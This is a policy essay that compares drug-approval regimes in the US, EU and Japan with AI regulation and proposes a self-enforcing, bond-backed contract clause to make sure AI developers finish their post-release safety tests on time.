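The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes one of the fuller cases for borrowing from the FDA. After interviewing 20 experts and comparing large AI models with the riskiest class of medical devices, it concluded that the models are at least as complex. It also concluded that developers should have to prove safety to a regulator before release, because there is little chance of recalling a model once its risks have spread. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?*, also urges governments to consider approval rules for frontier models. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers have already broken voluntary commitments.

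The AI Now Institute is more cautious. It calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might be used for. Its most useful finding for forecasters is that the FDA has the most power over a company just before a product reaches the market, and that this power drops sharply afterward.

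The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute probably overrate the FDA's fines. AI Now calls the agency's penalties a powerful deterrent, and Ada Lovelace says the FDA has a history of enforcing them. They may be right about other violations, but there is no publicly known case of a fine for a missed postmarketing study.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the opposite case. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The article argues that delays like this kill people whom nobody counts, and that an approval process for AI would repeat them across the whole economy while favoring large companies that can afford the paperwork. It also objects on free-speech grounds, since the models produce text.

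The point about hidden deaths is serious. But the article then makes a misleading comparison between the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug and the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. The longer figure covers everything from discovery onward, while the FDA's review takes less than a year. In any case, the critics are arguing about tests before release. If they are right that products should reach people sooner, it matters even more whether companies finish the tests they have postponed.

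Another objection, that the drug record is better than its critics say, is a fair defense of the drug program but doesn't transfer well to AI. Tibau and colleagues call their results "reassuring" because the most useful cancer drugs were confirmed fastest, and accelerated approval gets important drugs to patients about three years earlier. Of the cancer approvals that had reached an outcome, 77% ended in full approval. But this defense depends on studies that finish eventually, when most of the drugs are still in use. By the time an AI developer finishes a test at the same relative pace, many users may have moved to another model.

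American policy has combined elements of required and voluntary testing. In May 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that new models should be released after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that followed in June made government vetting voluntary. An article in Just Security says that this ruled out an FDA for AI, but that the order also created the tools a compulsory system would need.

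Others think the system is already compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the Fable shutdown and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and reports that the government declined to publish the framework it finalized in August. If they are right, a developer's promise to let the government test a model belongs with the legally required drug studies. But outsiders will struggle to score that promise because they can't see what the developer is required to do.

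### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts below are judgements and apply to promises that frontier developers make during 2027. A promise counts as kept only if the developer publishes complete results for the model it named, by the original date if one was given.

| Condition | Forecast | Number kept, out of 20, that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Date given, test under way, no successor due first | 70% on time | 9 or fewer, or 19 or more |
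| Date given, test not begun, no successor due first | 55% on time | 6 or fewer, or 16 or more |
| Date given, test not begun, successor due first | 40% on time | 3 or fewer, or 13 or more |
| No date, tests finished, only the report missing | 75% within three months of release | 10 or fewer, or 19 or more |
| No date, test not begun | 25% within six months of release | 1 or fewer, or 10 or more |

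The first three rows are the calculated chances, rounded. The fourth relies on cases such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report was late but arrived within weeks. The last row has the least evidence.

If the 20 promises are independent, the count has less than a 5% chance of refuting a correct forecast. One company's promises tend to be kept or broken together, so an auditor should choose the 20 from as many developers and releases as possible. Even then, the auditor could detect only large errors in the forecast with 20 promises.

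Five more forecasts cover withdrawal, regulation and incentives:

- If the US government orders a developer to suspend a hosted model, there is a 95% chance that the public will lose access within two days. A developer that kept serving the model for a week without a court's permission would count heavily against this.
- If a developer misses a test date and nothing else goes wrong, there is a 1% chance that anyone will take the model offline because of it. Two such withdrawals among the first 20 missed dates would refute this.
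- If a late test finds that a widely downloaded open-weight model is dangerous, there is a 97% chance that copies will still be publicly available a month later. A thorough search that found none would refute this.
- If a regulator gains the power to hold up a developer's next release over an overdue test, 80% of dated tests will be on time. A count of 12 or fewer out of 20 would refute this.
- There is a 65% chance that bad results published after release will take longer to appear than reassuring ones, as they did on drug labels for children. If the typical delay turns out to be the same or shorter for bad results, this forecast is wrong, and the incentive model probably matters less for AI than it does for drugs.

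## Writing a testing deadline that enforces itself

Most penalties for a missed study take effect only if an official acts. The FDA has to send a letter, open a proceeding or propose a withdrawal, and until it does, a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market. A self-executing consequence takes effect on the deadline unless someone acts to prevent it. For example, if a drug's licence expires, the company has to stop selling it.

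### Europe's one-year licences

The European Union approves some drugs on incomplete clinical data by giving them a conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) requires the company to apply for renewal at least six months before the authorisation expires and to report on the studies it owes. A committee of the European Medicines Agency then has 90 days to advise whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks and whether to keep or change the studies and their deadlines.

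The authorisation lapses automatically if the company doesn't apply. But a company with an unfinished study can still apply, and if it does so on time, its authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The regulation's stated reason is that medicines should leave the market only for reasons of public health.

Renewal has been close to routine. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* covers the 30 authorisations granted in the scheme's first ten years, to June 2016. None had ended because of an unfinished study. By then, 11 had become full authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two flu vaccines for commercial reasons.

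*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 cancer drugs until March 2025. Ten had converted to full authorisation, 14 were still conditional, and two had left the scheme. Only one of those two, belantamab mafodotin, left after the committee recommended against renewal. By the dates in the study, the 26 drugs passed about 70 anniversaries while still conditional, so one refusal is a rate of a little over 1%.

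Renewals may have been routine simply because the companies were doing the work. The European Medicines Agency reports that companies generally met their due dates and delivered 20 of 61 sets of data more than a month early. It extended only 11 of 87 obligations by over a year. But *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) found changes to the dates or contents of 27 of 69 obligations (39%). Four of the 14 cancer drugs that were still conditional had passed the last due date for their studies, one by three years. Some of their makers may have delivered the data and been waiting for a decision.

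Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long the scheme can take to remove a drug. It got its conditional authorisation in July 2014. The agency's committee first advised against renewal in 2023, the company appealed, and the Commission asked the committee to reconsider. The committee repeated its advice in January, June and October 2024, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*. The Commission refused renewal on March 28, 2025, because nobody had confirmed that the drug worked (European Medicines Agency's *Translarna*). The licence had a one-year term but lasted ten years and eight months, 18 months less than Makena's approval.

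The yearly renewal still has some value. It makes the company report on its studies, which some American sponsors fail to do, and makes a committee read the report.

### Japan's time limits

Japan uses longer terms for regenerative medicines, such as cell and gene therapies. The law limits the first term to seven years and any extension to three (quoted in Kishioka, 2026, *Japan’s Regulatory Framework and Recent Updates on Regenerative Medical Products*). The company must win approval again within the term. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* argued that this would make companies more likely to finish their studies than the American and European systems do.

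HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for severe heart failure, was an early test. Japan approved it in September 2015 after a seven-patient trial in which no patient's heart pumped better after six months. The company had five years to collect data on 60 treated patients and 120 others for comparison. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*, and in November 2018 the deadline was extended to September 2023.

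The company applied for full approval with data on 49 treated patients and 102 others. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data did not show longer survival or better heart function. The health ministry announced its decision on July 19, 2024, and the company decided to stop sales the next day. By then HeartSheet had been on the market for almost nine years, at about $99,000 per treatment.

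HeartSheet remained approved for about ten months after its extended deadline because Japan also keeps an approval in force while it considers a new application. The table compares the three systems.

| System | If the company does nothing | If it has applied but the evidence is weak | Who can move the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Approval continues | No application needed | The FDA |
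| European conditional authorisation | Lapses after one year | Continues until the Commission decides | The Commission, on the committee's advice |
| Japanese time-limited approval | Lapses after at most seven years, or ten with an extension | Continues until the ministry decides | The health minister, by up to three years |

Of the first four regenerative products that Japan approved this way, two had left the market by the end of July 2024. The other was Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked arteries, whose approval expired that June (Kishioka, *Regulatory Updates on Regenerative Medical Products in Japan*, 2025). That is a much higher rate than Europe's, but four products are very few, and weak evidence at approval could explain it as well as the time limit could. Companies also tend to use all the time they get. Stemirac, a stem cell therapy for spinal injuries, was approved in late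 December 2018. Its maker applied for full approval in November 2025 (Pharma Japan, *Nipro Files for Full Approval of Stemirac Cell Therapy*, 2025), about six weeks before the seventh anniversary of the first approval.

Japan has since added a rule worth copying. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2025) requires reviewers to assess the data and publish their report even if a company withdraws its product after applying for full approval, so the company can't hide a bad result by withdrawing.

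### An American bill, and lower prices

In March 2022 Representative Frank Pallone introduced the Accelerated Approval Integrity Act, which would have made accelerated approvals expire if companies did not confirm their drugs' benefit in time. Congress passed FDORA that December without automatic expiry.

Lower payment is a milder alternative. In 2021 the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid recommended larger discounts on drugs with accelerated approval, to end once the company won full approval. The discount would apply without anyone having to find the company at fault, and it would give the company a financial reason to finish testing the drug.

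Japan has adopted a version of this. After HeartSheet and Collategene came off its price lists, members of the country's reimbursement council asked for stricter pricing, according to Pharma Japan's *Chuikyo Urges Stricter Pricing Rules for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines* (2025). Under rules the council approved on January 14, 2026, the company gets half the usual profit margin where the price is based on the product's costs. It also gets no premium for usefulness, and the council reconsiders both at full approval (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *条件及び期限付き承認を受けた再生医療等製品に対する対応について*).

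Halving the margin affects the company far more than the buyer. If a treatment costs $100,000 to supply and the usual margin is 15% of the price, halving the margin lowers the price from about $117,600 to $108,100, or 8%, but cuts the profit on each treatment by more than half. The rules are too new to show whether companies finish their studies sooner.

AI has no national payer that could do the same, although a government or a large company buying access to a model could hold back part of its payment until a test is done. A bond works without a payer. The developer deposits money with a bank before release and gets it back when it delivers the test. Governments already use bonds to make mining companies restore the land they dig up.

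### What AI law requires now

Under Measure 7.7 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's AI code, a developer must give the European AI Office its full safety report by the time the model goes on sale. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it files an interim report at once and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the developer's case for accepting the risks, but it can leave out the test results behind that case and any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office could therefore lack this evidence for three weeks after the model goes on sale, which is more than a quarter of the usual time between flagship models.

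This extension covers only the paperwork, since the developer must still finish its full risk assessment before launch. Measure 7.7 also sets no penalty for a report that arrives after the 15 days. The code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text, warns that following it isn't conclusive proof of obeying the law. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act itself has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

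California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, under the terms the governor agreed with legislators in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

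The US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to top models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

| Rule | Deadline | What can follow a miss | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code, Measure 7.7 | At launch, or up to 15 business days later | Nothing under the measure itself | No |
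| EU AI Act | Duties throughout the model's life | A fine, if the Commission imposes one | No |
| California's SB 53 | By the time of deployment | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, if the attorney general sues | No |
| US framework of June 2026 | Access up to 30 days before release | No published penalty | No |

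So AI developers are in much the same position as drug companies with late safety studies. Someone has to notice the failure, decide to act and win the argument. The regulator may be short of staff here too. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

The European code comes closest to an automatic consequence by requiring a developer to reassess a material change to a model before releasing it. The developer has to hold back its own product, but the rule is clear and leaves no date to negotiate.

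### A model clause

A developer can rewrite a promise on its own website, so this clause is a contract between the developer, a bank and a certifier. It uses the invented model from the earlier forecasts, which earns $300 million a month in profit and has a successor due in about 75 days.

1. **Name the test and the version.** "An outside evaluator will run 300 independent hacking tasks on Model A, as released on March 1, 2027." The contract identifies the model by a fingerprint, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change. It also lists the safeguards and tools in use.
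2. **Require work to have begun.** "Before release, the evaluator will have a signed contract, access to the model and an agreed protocol, and will have run at least 30 of the tasks." A signed contract alone would be too easy, as Amtagvi's barely enrolled trial showed.
3. **Fix the date and the pass mark.** "The developer will publish the full results, and the certifier will confirm them, by April 30, 2027. The model passes if it solves 75 tasks or fewer. If it solves more, the developer will block hacking requests from unvetted users within seven days."
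4. **Say who certifies completion.** "The certifier did not run the test, and the developer can't dismiss it before the test is complete. It will confirm that the evaluator tested the named version and followed the protocol." A bad result delivered on time counts as complete.
5. **Set the automatic result.** "Without a certificate on April 30, the bank will pay $20 million of the developer's $80 million bond to a testing fund, then $10 million after each further full week. The developer will accept no new customers for Model A. It will release no more capable model until the certificate arrives, whether or not the deadline has passed."
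6. **Limit extensions.** "The developer may have one extension of up to 14 days. The certifier may grant it only for a cause that was outside the developer's control and that it could not have foreseen." The developer must apply at least 14 days before the deadline, and the certifier must publish its decision. If the certifier has had the complete results for more than five business days, the deadline moves by however long it takes beyond that.
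7. **Bind successors.** "Replacing, renaming or retiring Model A does not end this duty. Anyone who buys the model takes it on."

The pass mark depends on the number of tasks. If a model solves 75 of 300, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends to just under the 30% danger level in this example.

The bond is set higher than what the developer could gain by skipping the test, and the weekly payment is set higher than what it could gain from each week of delay. In the harshest case considered earlier, where a bad result would take the model offline until its successor arrived, skipping the test was worth about $68 million. Each week of delay was worth about $6.4 million. If a regulator had only a one-in-ten chance of collecting, the penalty for skipping would have to be about $680 million to have the same deterrent effect.

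Only the bond fully enforces itself, because the bank pays unless it receives a certificate. The other two restrictions still depend on the developer to close sign-ups and hold back its next model. Cloud companies that sell the model could make both firmer by agreeing not to open new accounts or offer the next model without the certificate.

### A missed deadline

Suppose the developer moves staff to the successor in April and stops fixing the faults that keep interrupting the evaluator's work.

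| Date in 2027 | What happens | Bond left |
|---|---|---|
| February 22 | The developer deposits the bond, and the evaluator runs its first 30 tasks | $80m |
| March 1 | Model A goes on sale | $80m |
| April 12 | The developer asks for an extension, and the certifier refuses because the developer chose to move its staff | $80m |
| April 30 | No certificate arrives, so the bank pays $20 million and sign-ups close | $60m |
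| May 7 | The bank pays another $10 million | $50m |
| May 14 | The bank pays another $10 million | $40m |
| May 17 | The successor's planned launch passes | $40m |
| May 20 | The certifier confirms the results, and the bank returns what is left | None held |
| May 21 | The successor goes on sale | None held |

The developer has lost $40 million of its bond. If the successor would have added $2 million a day in profit, delaying it four days costs another $8 million. Closing sign-ups might cost $10 million more, for a total of $58 million. In the harshest case, delaying the result by 20 days was worth about $18 million, so missing the deadline cost roughly three times what the developer could have gained.

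No official had to prove anything, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general would have to sue. The maximum penalty for one violation would equal about two and a half hours of profit from the model.

The forfeited money goes to a fund for independent testing. Neither the certifier nor the evaluator can draw on the fund, because if they could, either might profit by delaying the results.

### Where the clause could fail

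A hard deadline can produce a hurried test, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing interval. The pass mark offers some protection, because it is stricter for a smaller test. With 40 tasks, the model would have to solve seven or fewer (17.5%) to keep the top of the range below 30%. A model whose true rate is 20% has about a 99% chance of passing the 300-task test but only a 44% chance of passing the 40-task one. The pass mark doesn't guard against an evaluator who makes little effort to draw out what the model can do, so the protocol also has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of expert work, and the certifier has to check the logs.

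The restrictions could also hurt people who did nothing wrong, so the clause closes only new sign-ups. Businesses that have built software on Model A keep it, unlike Fable 5's users in June 2026. Europe made a similar allowance for patients taking Translarna. Its maker, PTC Therapeutics (2025), said that individual countries could still allow the drug's use after the authorisation ended. But this allowance leaves existing users with a model that nobody has finished testing. If the missing test concerns weapons or hacking, the clause should also switch off the relevant abilities for everyone except vetted users.

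A developer could also negotiate a deadline so distant that it never matters. Nine of the 26 European cancer drugs had a final due date more than five years after authorisation. The ban on a successor removes most of the benefit of a distant deadline, because it applies from the first day. A developer that wants to launch its next flagship in 75 days has to finish the test by then, even if the contract allows a year. The 60 days in the example are about twice the 28 considered enough for most evaluations under the European code.

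But the ban is the part developers will resist most, since a rival without such a clause could launch first. It would be easier to accept if several developers signed together or a law applied to all of them. The ban also needs an exception for security fixes, and perhaps for a successor that is clearly safer than the model it replaces.

Judging by the drug record, waivers are probably the greatest danger. The FDA grants most requests for more time on children's studies, and HeartSheet's makers got three extra years after recruiting almost nobody. Each extension may have been kind to patients or fair to the company, but companies learn to expect more of them. The clause allows a single short extension, and the developer can't get a second by applying late. A government may still need to lift the restrictions in an emergency, for example if hospitals need a model that is closed to new sign-ups.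 It should be able to do that without returning the bond, so that the waiver helps users without reversing the developer's loss.

For open-weight models, only the bond and the ban on a successor help enforce the testing deadline, so a developer should finish tests for serious dangers before releasing the weights.

### Who could certify the test

The developer's executives are the wrong people to certify the test, because they would be deciding whether their company loses $80 million. A government body is more independent, but it may be slow, as the FDA was with reports on its pre-2007 studies. The clause therefore stops the countdown to the deadline when the certifier is late.

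Evaluators who already work inside the companies are a promising choice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

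People in this position can check what outsiders usually can't, such as which checkpoint the evaluator tested and whether the developer left out failed runs. The publishing limits also matter less for a certificate than for a report, because a certificate needs only the test, the version, the date and the word "complete", none of which is a trade secret. The contract should exempt the certificate from redaction and delay. Otherwise a developer could use a dispute over one paragraph of the report to hold up the certificate, or to blame the certifier for a missed date.

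Under the European code, a developer can arrange for its outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. Where details need to stay confidential, a certifier could similarly publish only the certificate and send its full reasons directly to a regulator.

Unlike bank examiners, whom the law puts in banks, the evaluators are at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it. A developer that expected to miss a deadline could therefore narrow their access or end the arrangement. The contract should treat either step as a missed deadline unless a replacement acceptable to the bank starts within ten business days.

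METR also works at both companies, and it both runs and reviews evaluations. If METR runs the hacking tasks, someone else should certify them. OpenAI can choose from three other organizations, provided it includes the test in their agreed work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights, so Anthropic would have to expand both for one of them before the clause could work there.
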